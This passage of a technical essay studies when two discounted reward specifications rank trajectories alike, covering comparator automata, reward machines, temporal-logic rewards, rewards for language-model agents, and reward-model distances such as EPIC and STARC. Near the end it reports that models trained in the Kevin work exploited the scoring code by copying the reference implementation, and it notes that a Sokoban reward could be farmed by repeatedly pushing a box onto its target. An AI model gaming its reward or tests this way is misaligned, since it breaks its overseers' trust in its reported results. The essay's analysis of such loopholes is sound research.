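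Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi (2022) introduced a suitable tool, the comparator automaton, in *Comparator Automata in Quantitative Verification*. It reads two infinite sequences of rewards, one number from each at a time, and accepts the pair if their totals have a given relation, such as "the first is less than the second". Bansal et al. prove that finite comparators for discounted sums with a rational factor exist exactly when the factor is a whole number.

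The construction resembles subtraction by hand. A discounted sum with λ = 10 is like a decimal number whose digits may be larger than 9. The automaton guesses the digits of the difference between the two totals one at a time, storing the current digit and a carry, which each have finitely many possible values. If the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to μ, the automaton has on the order of μ²/λ states.

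We can get a simpler, deterministic comparator from the gaps used for ambiguous specifications. It stores the difference between the two running totals, multiplied by the discounting so far. This gap h starts at 0. When the next two rewards are r and s, it becomes

h′ = λ·(h + r − s).

As before, later rewards can make up a gap of at most Tλ/(λ − 1), where T is the largest difference between two rewards. There are three possible outcomes:

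- If h rises above Tλ/(λ − 1), the first total is larger.
- If h falls below −Tλ/(λ − 1), the second total is larger.
- If h stays within these limits forever, the totals are equal.

As with the earlier gaps, when λ is a whole number we need to store only finitely many values of h, and these values are whole numbers if the rewards are.

For the trajectories 1 0 0 0 … and 0 1 1 1 …, the limit at λ = 2 is 2. The gap is 2 × 1 = 2 after the first step and 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 after every later step, so the trajectories tie. At λ = 3, the limit is 1.5 and the gap after the first step is 3, which exceeds the limit, so that step is enough to show that the first trajectory ranks higher.

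### Deciding whether two rankings are the same

Bansal and colleagues use comparators to compare two automata on the same trajectory. To compare rankings, we can instead use one comparator for each specification and give both the same pair of trajectories. We derived this method from their construction, and it does not appear as a result in their paper.

Suppose A and B are deterministic and each has a constant whole-number factor. We build a graph whose nodes store the states of A and B on each of two trajectories, w and v, and the gap between w and v under each of A and B. Each edge adds one action to w and one action to v. When a gap leaves its limits, we replace it permanently with "above" or "below".

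The rankings differ exactly when some pair of trajectories w and v has A(w) > A(v) but B(w) ≤ B(v), or the same with A and B exchanged. Because the graph is finite, any such pair leads to a reachable loop on which one specification's outcome is "above" and the other's is "below" or still within its limits. Conversely, following a path into such a loop and repeating the loop forever gives two trajectories that the specifications order differently. A standard graph search finds these loops, so whether two specifications rank trajectories alike is decidable.

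For example, changing the factor from 3 to 2 in the specification with rewards 0 and 1 changes the ranking. For the pair 1 0 0 0 … and 0 1 1 1 …, the outcome is "above" with factor 3, but with factor 2 the gap stays at 2 forever. The search finds this loop and reports that the rankings differ. Factors 3 and 4 give the same ranking because the gap always leaves its limits at the first difference, in the same direction under both factors.

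The graph is manageable for small specifications. If A and B have five states each, rewards from 0 to 10 and factor 2, the limit is 20. Each gap then has 41 possible values plus two final outcomes, so there are at most 5⁴ × 43², or about 1.2 million, nodes. With ten actions, each node has 100 outgoing edges. Larger rewards increase the number of possible gaps, but storing one node still takes little memory, so the search needs only polynomial memory.

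The two factors may differ because each specification has its own gap. We can make ambiguous specifications deterministic first, as long as their factors are constant whole numbers. The method also covers discount rules that depend only on the step number, such as a factor that alternates between 2 and 3, because w and v then always have the same accumulated discount. For finite trajectories, we add an "end" action, after which the reward is always 0.

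A comparator for one specification is a finite description of its ranking. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (2025) uses such descriptions instead of numerical rewards, defining each player's preferences with an automaton that reads two infinite plays of a game in step. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) continues this work without requiring the preference relation to have any other properties, so the relation need not be a consistent ordering.

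No finite comparator exists at γ = 0.99, so this method fails. Bansal and colleagues mention later work in which finite comparators handle approximate discounted sums for discount factors between 1 and 2, which include 1/γ = 100/99. When both specifications have only one state, the earlier argument about ties shows that the lottery test also decides exactly whether they rank trajectories the same way.

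### When the discount depends on the actions

Storing one gap is enough only if both trajectories have the same accumulated discount. If action 0 divides all later rewards by 2 and action 1 divides them by 3, the next reward counts about 3,300 times as much after twenty 0s as after twenty 1s. A comparator would also have to store this ratio, which can grow without limit.

There is no general way around this because the tie problem is undecidable. The tie problem is to decide whether two deterministic specifications with different discount rules give the same value to some finite trajectory. We can combine two such specifications, A and B, into a single specification C, which applies A to the rest of the trajectory if the first action is x and B if it is y. If x and y both have reward 0 and the same discount factor, then C gives x followed by w the same value as y followed by w exactly when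 A(w) = B(w).

If an algorithm could build a finite comparator for every such C, we could solve the tie problem by restricting the comparator to pairs that are identical after the first action and searching for a tie. So no algorithm can build finite comparators for all deterministic specifications with action-dependent discounting.

A related result suggests that infinite trajectories are no easier. If we plot the point (A(w), B(w)) for every infinite trajectory w of two one-state specifications, the points form a fractal, and a tie is a point on the diagonal. Dube's *Undecidable Problems in Fractal Geometry* also uses the Post correspondence problem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a fractal from a general family of this kind meets a given line segment.

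These arguments don't prove that same ranking is undecidable. The tie problem compares the values of one trajectory under two specifications, and the argument with C works only if we restrict the comparison to pairs with identical endings. Same ranking concerns all pairs, and an algorithm might decide it without finding individual ties. Linear algebra already decides equivalence for different discount rules, even though the tie problem is undecidable.

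No published result seems to settle whether an algorithm can always decide if two specifications rank trajectories alike when discounts depend on the actions. The closest question that Boker and Hefetz leave open is about containment, which compares the two specifications' values on the same trajectory rather than their rankings.

Two partial methods still work for deterministic specifications. One applies the earlier search to pairs of finite trajectories, in order of length, until it finds a pair that the specifications rank differently. If the rankings agree on all finite trajectories, the search never ends.

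We can show that two rankings are the same by generalising the proof for the lexicographic example. For each state of a specification and each action, the discounted game gives the lowest and highest value that the rest of the trajectory can have if it starts with that action. If the ranges for different actions don't overlap, the first difference between two trajectories decides which is better. So A and B have the same ranking if, at every reachable pair of states, the ranges within each specification don't overlap and both specifications put them in the same order. The test takes polynomial time and works for any rational discount factors.

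In the lexicographic example, the ranges are:

| | Starting with action 0 | Starting with action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1/2 | 1 to 3/2 |
| B | 0 to 3/4 | 1 to 3/2 |

If the ranges overlap, the test is inconclusive. With rewards 0 and 1 and a constant γ = 0.99, the ranges are 0 to 99 and 1 to 100, so the test is useful mainly when discounting is strong or each choice matters much more than all later ones.

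## Which reward functions used in training fit these checks

Most reward functions used to train agents are deterministic, so they are among the specifications that take the least computation to compare, even at γ = 0.99. Difficulties arise mostly when a training setup has steps that don't discount (γ = 1), or when the reward comes from a neural network instead of a small automaton.

| Setup | What sets the discount | Deterministic? | Every γ below 1? | Exact check |
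|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step actions (options) | The action's duration | Yes, if the trajectory includes the duration | Yes | Propagation test or linear algebra |
| Reward machines | One constant γ | Yes | Usually | Propagation test |
| Temporal-logic tasks | Whether the step is accepting | Yes, if the automaton's choices count as actions | Not always | Propagation test or linear algebra, with restrictions if γ = 1 |
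| Language-model agents with rule-based rewards | Whether the step ends a turn | Yes | Often not | Propagation test on finished episodes |
| Learned reward models | The training algorithm | Yes, but far too large | Varies | None that is practical |

### Options and reward machines

An option is an action that takes several steps, such as "drive to the loading bay". Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999. An option that lasts k steps yields the discounted sum of the rewards along the way and multiplies the value of what follows by γᵏ. The discount therefore depends on the action even though γ is constant.

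To write this as an automaton, we treat each pair of an option and its duration as one letter. Durations need an upper limit so that there are finitely many letters. No discount factor exceeds γ, so all the methods for deterministic specifications apply.

A plausible mistake is to multiply by γ once per option instead of once per step. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot can make a delivery worth 1 in ten steps or a delivery worth 0.5 in two. The correct values are 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and 0.9² × 0.5 ≈ 0.41, so the short trip is better. With the mistake, the values are 0.9 and 0.45, so the long trip appears better. The two versions have different discount rules, so we need the linear-algebra search, which finds a counterexample with only two letters.

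Some planners store only an option's average discount. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an option that takes one or three steps with equal probability has an average discount of (0.9 + 0.729)/2 ≈ 0.81. Using this average gives the right expected values if what happens next doesn't depend on the option's duration, but it gives the wrong values for individual trajectories, so an exact check fails.

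Reward machines fit even more easily. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced them in 2018 as finite-state machines that read events, such as "picked up coffee", and determine the reward. This matches the definition of a deterministic reward specification, except that the discount is the learner's constant γ. If a machine's rewards also depend on the environment's state, the propagation test has to include the environment in the product.

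For example, suppose one machine gives a reward of 1 when a robot with coffee reaches the office, which ends the episode. A second machine gives 0.45 for picking up the coffee, −0.05 for each step spent carrying it elsewhere, and 0.5 for delivering it. With γ = 0.9, the propagation test assigns the constant 0.5 to the state "has coffee" and 0 to the others, and finds no conflict. If the robot picks up the coffee, carries it elsewhere for one step and then delivers it, both machines give a discounted return of 0.81. Toro Icarte and colleagues later proposed computing shaping potentials automatically from the machine, and the same test could check whether an implementation computes them correctly.

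### Tasks written in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a language for specifying tasks such as "keep returning to the charger and never enter the stairwell". Software can translate a formula into an automaton that visits accepting states infinitely often exactly when the trajectory satisfies the formula. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) explains that an agent that sees both the automaton's state and the environment's state needs no other memory to act optimally.

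*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) turned such automata into rewards by making the discount depend on the state. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which an accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and has discount factor γ_B. All other states give no reward and have a larger discount factor, γ.

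The undecidability proof used these same rewards to encode the counters. If γ = 1, a trajectory that makes k accepting visits has value 1 − γ_Bᵏ, and one that makes infinitely many has value 1. The expected value then approximates the probability of completing the task.

The 2019 paper keeps every factor below 1, which puts the reward within the theory for infinite trajectories, and proves that the value approaches this probability as γ tends to 1. How close γ must be to 1 depends on how rarely the agent reaches accepting states. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, a trajectory that visits an accepting state at every tenth step, starting with the first, satisfies the formula but has value of only about 0.53. A trajectory that makes 100 accepting visits in a row and then never makes another violates the formula but has value 0.63. Raising γ to 0.99999 gives the successful trajectory a value of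 0.99, which correctly ranks it above the failing one.

Setting γ = 1 avoids such errors, and several later papers allow it. For example, *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) uses a discount factor that may equal 1, and its rewards depend on a counter and are nonzero only in accepting states.

But γ = 1 causes a different problem, which is that the Bellman equation can have more than one solution. Learning algorithms rely on this equation, which sets a state's value equal to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Xuan and colleagues give an example where one action leads to an accepting state and another to a dead end, both of which repeat forever. At the dead end, the equation with γ = 1 reduces to V = V, so any number solves it. If a learner settles on V = 2, it will prefer the dead end to the accepting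 state, which is worth 1. They prove that the correct values are the only solution if γ is below 1, or if γ = 1 and the solution is required to be 0 wherever the agent can no longer reach an accepting state.

The propagation test has the same weakness. Suppose a second specification is identical except that it gives a reward of 2 for entering the dead end. The test assigns the dead end the constant 2, and propagating this constant around the loop there gives 1 × (2 − 0) = 2, so the test finds no conflict and passes. Yet the trajectory is worth 0 under one specification and 2 under the other. The earlier proof required the accumulated discounting to grow without limit, but it stops growing in the dead end.

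The remedy is similar too. If both specifications give zero reward on undiscounted steps, we only need to also require the constant to be 0 at every state on an undiscounted loop. A trajectory is either discounted infinitely often, in which case the earlier proof works, or ends up in such a loop, where no difference is left.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes how automata translated from formulas can be nondeterministic in their initial part. An automaton may have to guess, for example, when a robot has left a room for the last time. Xuan and colleagues make each guess an extra action of the agent, so the specification is deterministic on trajectories that include these actions.

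If designers care only about the physical actions, the specification is ambiguous: the same sequence of actions can have several runs, and the most favourable one sets the score. These runs can reach accepting states at different times, so they can discount the same step differently. Equivalence is undecidable for such automata in general. However, these specifications have only one kind of reward, and the proof doesn't show that equivalence is undecidable in that special case.

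### One formula, two reward functions

Two correct translations of the same formula can give different rewards. For the formula "a happens infinitely often", one automaton might enter an accepting state after every a, and another after every second a. With γ = 1, both give 1 to every trajectory that satisfies the formula. But a trajectory with 138 a's followed by b forever gets 1 − 0.99¹³⁸ ≈ 0.75 under the first automaton and 1 − 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50 under the second.

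As γ_B moves closer to 1, the largest gap stays at about 1/4 but occurs after more a's. For a fixed policy in a finite environment, the gap does vanish, because a failing agent makes only finitely many accepting visits and both expected values approach the same probability.

The two automata discount at different times, so the propagation test doesn't apply. The linear-algebra search still works on finite trajectories because it doesn't require factors above 1, and it finds a difference after a single *a*. Its extension to infinite trajectories fails at γ = 1 because it tests only trajectories that end by repeating *a* forever, and both automata assign 1 to all of those.

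### Language-model agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent built on such a model alternates between writing a response and receiving an observation, and each exchange is a turn. The designer has to decide whether to discount future rewards per token or per turn.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Turn-PPO* that γ must stay at 1 when each token is a step. A trajectory can contain thousands of tokens, and at γ = 0.999 a reward 3,000 tokens away keeps only 5% of its weight. When they treated each turn as a step instead, γ = 0.99 worked best on a simulated shopping site.

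Recent papers have made a range of choices:

- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, train an agent on bandit problems, where it chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average payouts. They use different factors for tokens and turns in a single return.
- Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, compute two separate returns from the same rewards, one over tokens and one over turns. Their tasks include shopping and household chores.
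- Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, train a model to write fast programs for graphics processors, with several attempts at each task.
- *EPO* (2025) gives a reward of 0 or 1 at the end of a household or science task and doesn't discount at all.

| Return | γ after a token within a response | γ after a turn |
|---|---|---|
| *When Greedy Wins* | 1 | 0.95 |
| *VETTA*, over tokens | 1 | 1 |
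| *VETTA*, over turns | Not applicable | 0.95 |
| *Turn-PPO* | Not applicable | 0.99 |
| *Kevin* | Not applicable | 0.4 |
| *EPO* | Not applicable | 1 |

*When Greedy Wins* uses a simple action-dependent discount of 0.95 after the last token of a response and 1 after every other token. The propagation test remains valid because responses have at most 1,024 tokens, so the accumulated discounting keeps growing, whereas an endless response would add none.

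If γ = 1 throughout, as in *EPO*, the test works only for episodes that end. We add an "end" action and require the terminal state to have the constant 0. The test then passes exactly when two specifications give every finished episode the same total reward, provided the agent can reach the end from every state.

Whether a reward function fits these checks also depends on how the training code treats the last turn. *When Greedy Wins* stops after 50 turns but adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed. Potential shaping lowers an accurate estimate by exactly the potential of the state at the cutoff, which cancels the leftover potential. VETTA counts no reward after the last turn, so the final potential must be zero, as usual.

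### Checking some of these rewards by hand

*When Greedy Wins* also uses two reward functions that the lottery test can compare. The original reward is the payout of the chosen arm (one of the available options). To reduce noise, Chen and colleagues try a "strategic" reward, which rescales the arms' average payouts so that the worst arm earns 0 and the best earns 1. They write that this doesn't change the optimal policy in theory.

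Within one bandit problem, the two rewards rank the arms the same way, because the expected strategic reward is the expected original reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. But the constants differ between problems, and the agent doesn't know which problem it faces. Suppose there is a 40% chance that two arms have mean rewards of 2 and 0, and a 60% chance that they have mean rewards of 0 and 1. For a single choice, the first arm has the higher expected original reward, 0.8 against 0.6, but the second has the higher expected strategic reward, 0.6 against 0.4. Over 50 turns the agent can find out which problem it has, so the effect is probably smaller, but the two rewards still don't give the same preferences over lotteries.

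VETTA's two returns disagree in a similar way. Suppose an agent can either try a shortcut that succeeds on turn 2 with probability 60% and otherwise fails, or use a slow method that always succeeds on turn 15. The slow method has the higher token return (1 versus 0.6), but the shortcut has the higher turn return (0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 versus 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). VETTA sets the overall credit for a response from the turn return and uses the token return only to distribute credit within the response. An equivalence check can compare either return with another specification, but it doesn't cover the training signal that combines them.

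In *Kevin*, a correct program scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scores 0. Each attempt's reward is its own score plus the scores of later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.4 per attempt. If three attempts score 0, 1.3 and 2.3, the first earns 0 + 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.16 × 2.3 ≈ 0.89, even though it is incorrect.

Baronio and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with the largest discounted score. This rule is an ambiguous specification in which each run counts one attempt and the value is the maximum over all runs. The two rules rank trajectories differently. Four attempts that score 1.3 each are worth 2.11 under the sum and 1.3 under the maximum, while one attempt that scores 1.6, followed by three failures, is worth 1.6 under both. In their experiments, the sum with γ = 0.4 improved most over eight attempts. The inverse of 0.4 is 5/2, so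 comparing two such maximum rules on infinite trajectories would fall under the open case. With at most eight attempts and rounded scores, we can list all the possibilities.

The training algorithm can make some differences irrelevant. *Kevin* subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same task and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling every score has no effect. But adding 1 to every score has an effect, because with four attempts the first attempt's reward rises by 1.62 and the last attempt's by only 1.

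*VAGEN* (2025) trains agents that act on images, with one discount factor between turns and another between tokens, and *Beyond Prediction* (2026) adopts the same scheme. In both, the token rewards are penalties for drifting from a reference model, so they depend on the agent's current policy. The same trajectory can then have different total rewards at different points in training, and no fixed specification describes the token rewards. An equivalence check can still cover the rewards for whole turns.

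For the box-pushing game Sokoban, *VAGEN* lists a reward of 10 for solving the puzzle, −0.1 for each step that leaves it unsolved, and 1 for each box pushed onto a target. Its puzzles have only one box, so the box reward raises the value of success from 10 to 11. With two boxes, the agent could repeatedly push one on and off its target, earning 1 each time it goes on, because no penalty is listed for pushing it off. The propagation test would detect this when comparing the rewards with and without the box reward, because returning to the same state would give that state a second constant.

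### Why a discount might depend on the action

Practitioners mostly choose these discount factors because they work in training. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask instead which discounting follows from a designer's preferences. They start with preferences between lotteries over finite histories. Four standard axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory guarantee that expected values of some function u represent these preferences. The axioms require that:

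- any two lotteries are comparable;
- preferences are transitive;
- mixing the same alternative into two lotteries doesn't change which is better;
- if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. It says that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Preferences alone don't come with units, so the axiom expresses this through lotteries. Suppose γ(t) = 1/2. The designer must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

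- t followed by A with probability 2/3, or B with probability 1/3;
- t followed by B with probability 2/3, or A with probability 1/3.

If A is worth 4, B is worth 0 and t has reward r, both lotteries are worth 2r/3 + 4/3.

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a reward function r such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

with the empty history worth 0. This is the value of a deterministic reward specification with a single state. Nothing in the axioms makes γ(t) the same for every step, so a constant discount factor is an additional assumption.

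By the theorem, r is also unique up to a positive multiple. Two one-state specifications with the same lottery preferences over finite histories must therefore have proportional rewards, and they must have the same discount factors unless every history is equally good. Rewards need not be proportional for preferences over infinite trajectories to match. In the earlier example with factors 2 and 3, rewards of 5 and 7 gave the same lottery preferences over infinite trajectories as rewards of 0 and 1. Their preferences over finite histories differ, because taking action 0 once is better than doing nothing if its reward is 5, but only as good as doing nothing if its reward is 0.

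The theorem allows γ(t) = 1, which the automata theory excludes, and γ(t) = 0, which ends an episode and has no counterpart in the λ notation. If γ is 1 for every step, the designer doesn't care which of two equally likely histories an extra step delays. For tasks that go on indefinitely, one policy is better than another if it is at least as good from some time onward, so the totals don't have to converge.

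Some reasonable goals violate the fifth axiom. For example, if the agent should take a different action in the second state than in the first, the better second action depends on the first, which no factor γ(t) can express. Bowling and colleagues point to later work that solves this by adding memory to the state, as an automaton with several states does. Other goals violate the standard axioms, so no reward specification can represent them. One example is maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit.

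### Rewards inferred with the wrong discount

People's discounting also seems to violate the fifth axiom. As Skalse and Abate note, behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant γ. In a simple version, a reward after n steps has weight 1/(1 + n). A person would then choose 1 now over 1.5 at the next step, because the later reward is worth only 0.75. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth about 0.091 and 0.125, so the preference reverses. If γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, adding the same neutral steps in front of two histories should never reverse the preference between them.

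No finite automaton can discount hyperbolically, because the factors at successive steps are 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, which are all different and approach 1. An approximation could follow this pattern for a fixed number of steps and then keep using the last factor.

This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour and usually assumes a constant γ. Suppose a person with γ = 0.5 chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 1.8 at the next step. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is less than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

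Errors can be much larger because behaviour doesn't reveal the shaping potential. With γ = 0.99 and a potential Φ, the shaping term for a move from state s to s′ is 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which equals

(0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) + 0.04Φ(s′).

The part in brackets doesn't change the behaviour of an agent with γ = 0.95, but the rest rewards it for entering s′. If the potential of s′ is 1,000, this reward is 40. Someone who infers a reward function at one discount factor and trains an agent at another can therefore get completely different behaviour, even if the inferred rewards explain the original behaviour perfectly.

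In a 2024 conference paper on the sensitivity of inverse reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate proved that even mild errors in the assumed model, including in the discount factor, can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In another paper from that year, they studied agents that don't discount exponentially and found that behaviour often reveals too little about such an agent's rewards to identify the best policy.

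### Comparing neural reward models

Many reward functions are now neural networks trained on people's judgements. A reward model for text typically scores a complete response. The problem is technically finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, and no algorithm can list the states of an automaton that large.

Researchers instead estimate a distance between two reward functions from samples, after removing the differences that don't affect preferences. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced the best-known distance, EPIC, in 2020. To remove potential shaping, EPIC replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) by

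R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, A and S′ are random states and actions drawn from fixed distributions. If R contains the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first expected reward cancels γΦ(s′), the second cancels −Φ(s), and the averages that remain cancel each other.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. Differences in scale and zero point don't affect ρ. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If the sampling covers every transition, a distance of 0 means that the two reward functions differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor.

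Gleave and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the reward an agent loses by being optimal for the wrong reward function. The bound is proportional to the EPIC distance and to 1/(1 − γ). It also grows if the agents visit some transitions much more often than those transitions appear in the samples.

EPIC doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities, so it can report a difference between rewards that have the same expected value in that environment, as in the earlier coin-flip example. STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and other colleagues proposed in 2023, takes these probabilities into account. One version adjusts the rewards by computing the values V of a fixed policy and replacing each reward by the expected value of

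R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s).

It then divides the result by its size and measures the distance between the two adjusted functions. The distance is 0 exactly when both reward functions rank all policies in that environment the same way. Ranking policies the same way is a weaker condition than having the same preferences over lotteries on all conceivable trajectories, but it is enough for training in that environment.

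The STARC distance between two reward functions bounds regret from above and below. If one policy scores at least as well as another under the second reward function, its loss relative to the other under the first, as a fraction of the range between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. Conversely, a large distance guarantees that some such pair of policies has a large loss.

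EPIC and STARC both assume one constant γ and one environment. If the discount depends on the action, EPIC no longer removes shaping completely. For an action with factor 0.5 and an assumed γ of 0.4, a potential of 6 leaves an unwanted reward of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so EPIC can report a difference between two equivalent specifications. The STARC adjustment is easily repaired by using each action's own discount factor, both in the formula and in computing V. Shaping then lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s) and cancels as before. The published regret bounds would still need new proofs for this case.

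A distance estimated from samples can also miss differences on rare transitions. If one in every 100,000 transitions is a collision, 10,000 random samples have about a 90% chance of containing none. Two reward models could then assign different rewards to collisions and still have an estimated distance of 0.

The discount factor doesn't matter for a reward model that scores a complete response in one step. If the model adds the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt, comparing those responses can't reveal it. A fair comparison of two such models therefore requires subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before computing the correlation between their scores.

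### Evidence of practical use

No one seems to have published a discounted-sum equivalence check on a reward function used to train an agent. The closest evidence is a 2018 study by Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi, who implemented two algorithms for checking containment between discounted-sum automata. One converts automata to a deterministic form and uses linear programming, and the other uses comparator automata. They found that the two algorithms complement each other, but they tested them on randomly generated automata rather than on reward functions used in training.

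Work on comparing real reward functions mostly relies on rankings. RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, mainly tests whether a reward model picks the best of four responses. Muslimani and colleagues introduced a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of trajectory distributions matches a person's. In a study with 11 practitioners, having this measure raised by 41% the rate at which they chose a reward function that trained a good agent. Neither method covers all trajectories, but both work without a finite automaton.

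Exact checks are easiest to try on reward machines and temporal-logic rewards, because their designers have already built the automata. Ordinary reward code is harder to check because it often reads continuous quantities, such as positions or running times. Someone has to group these into finitely many letters first, and the check then covers only differences that the letters can represent.

The score in *Kevin* depends on whether a program is correct and how fast it runs, so a natural alphabet would consist of "incorrect" and "correct" with a rounded speed. Baronio and colleagues found that models could exploit the scoring code, for example by copying the reference implementation instead of writing their own, and added strict rules to prevent this. If the letters record only the measured correctness and speed, an equivalence check between the versions with and without these rules would pass.
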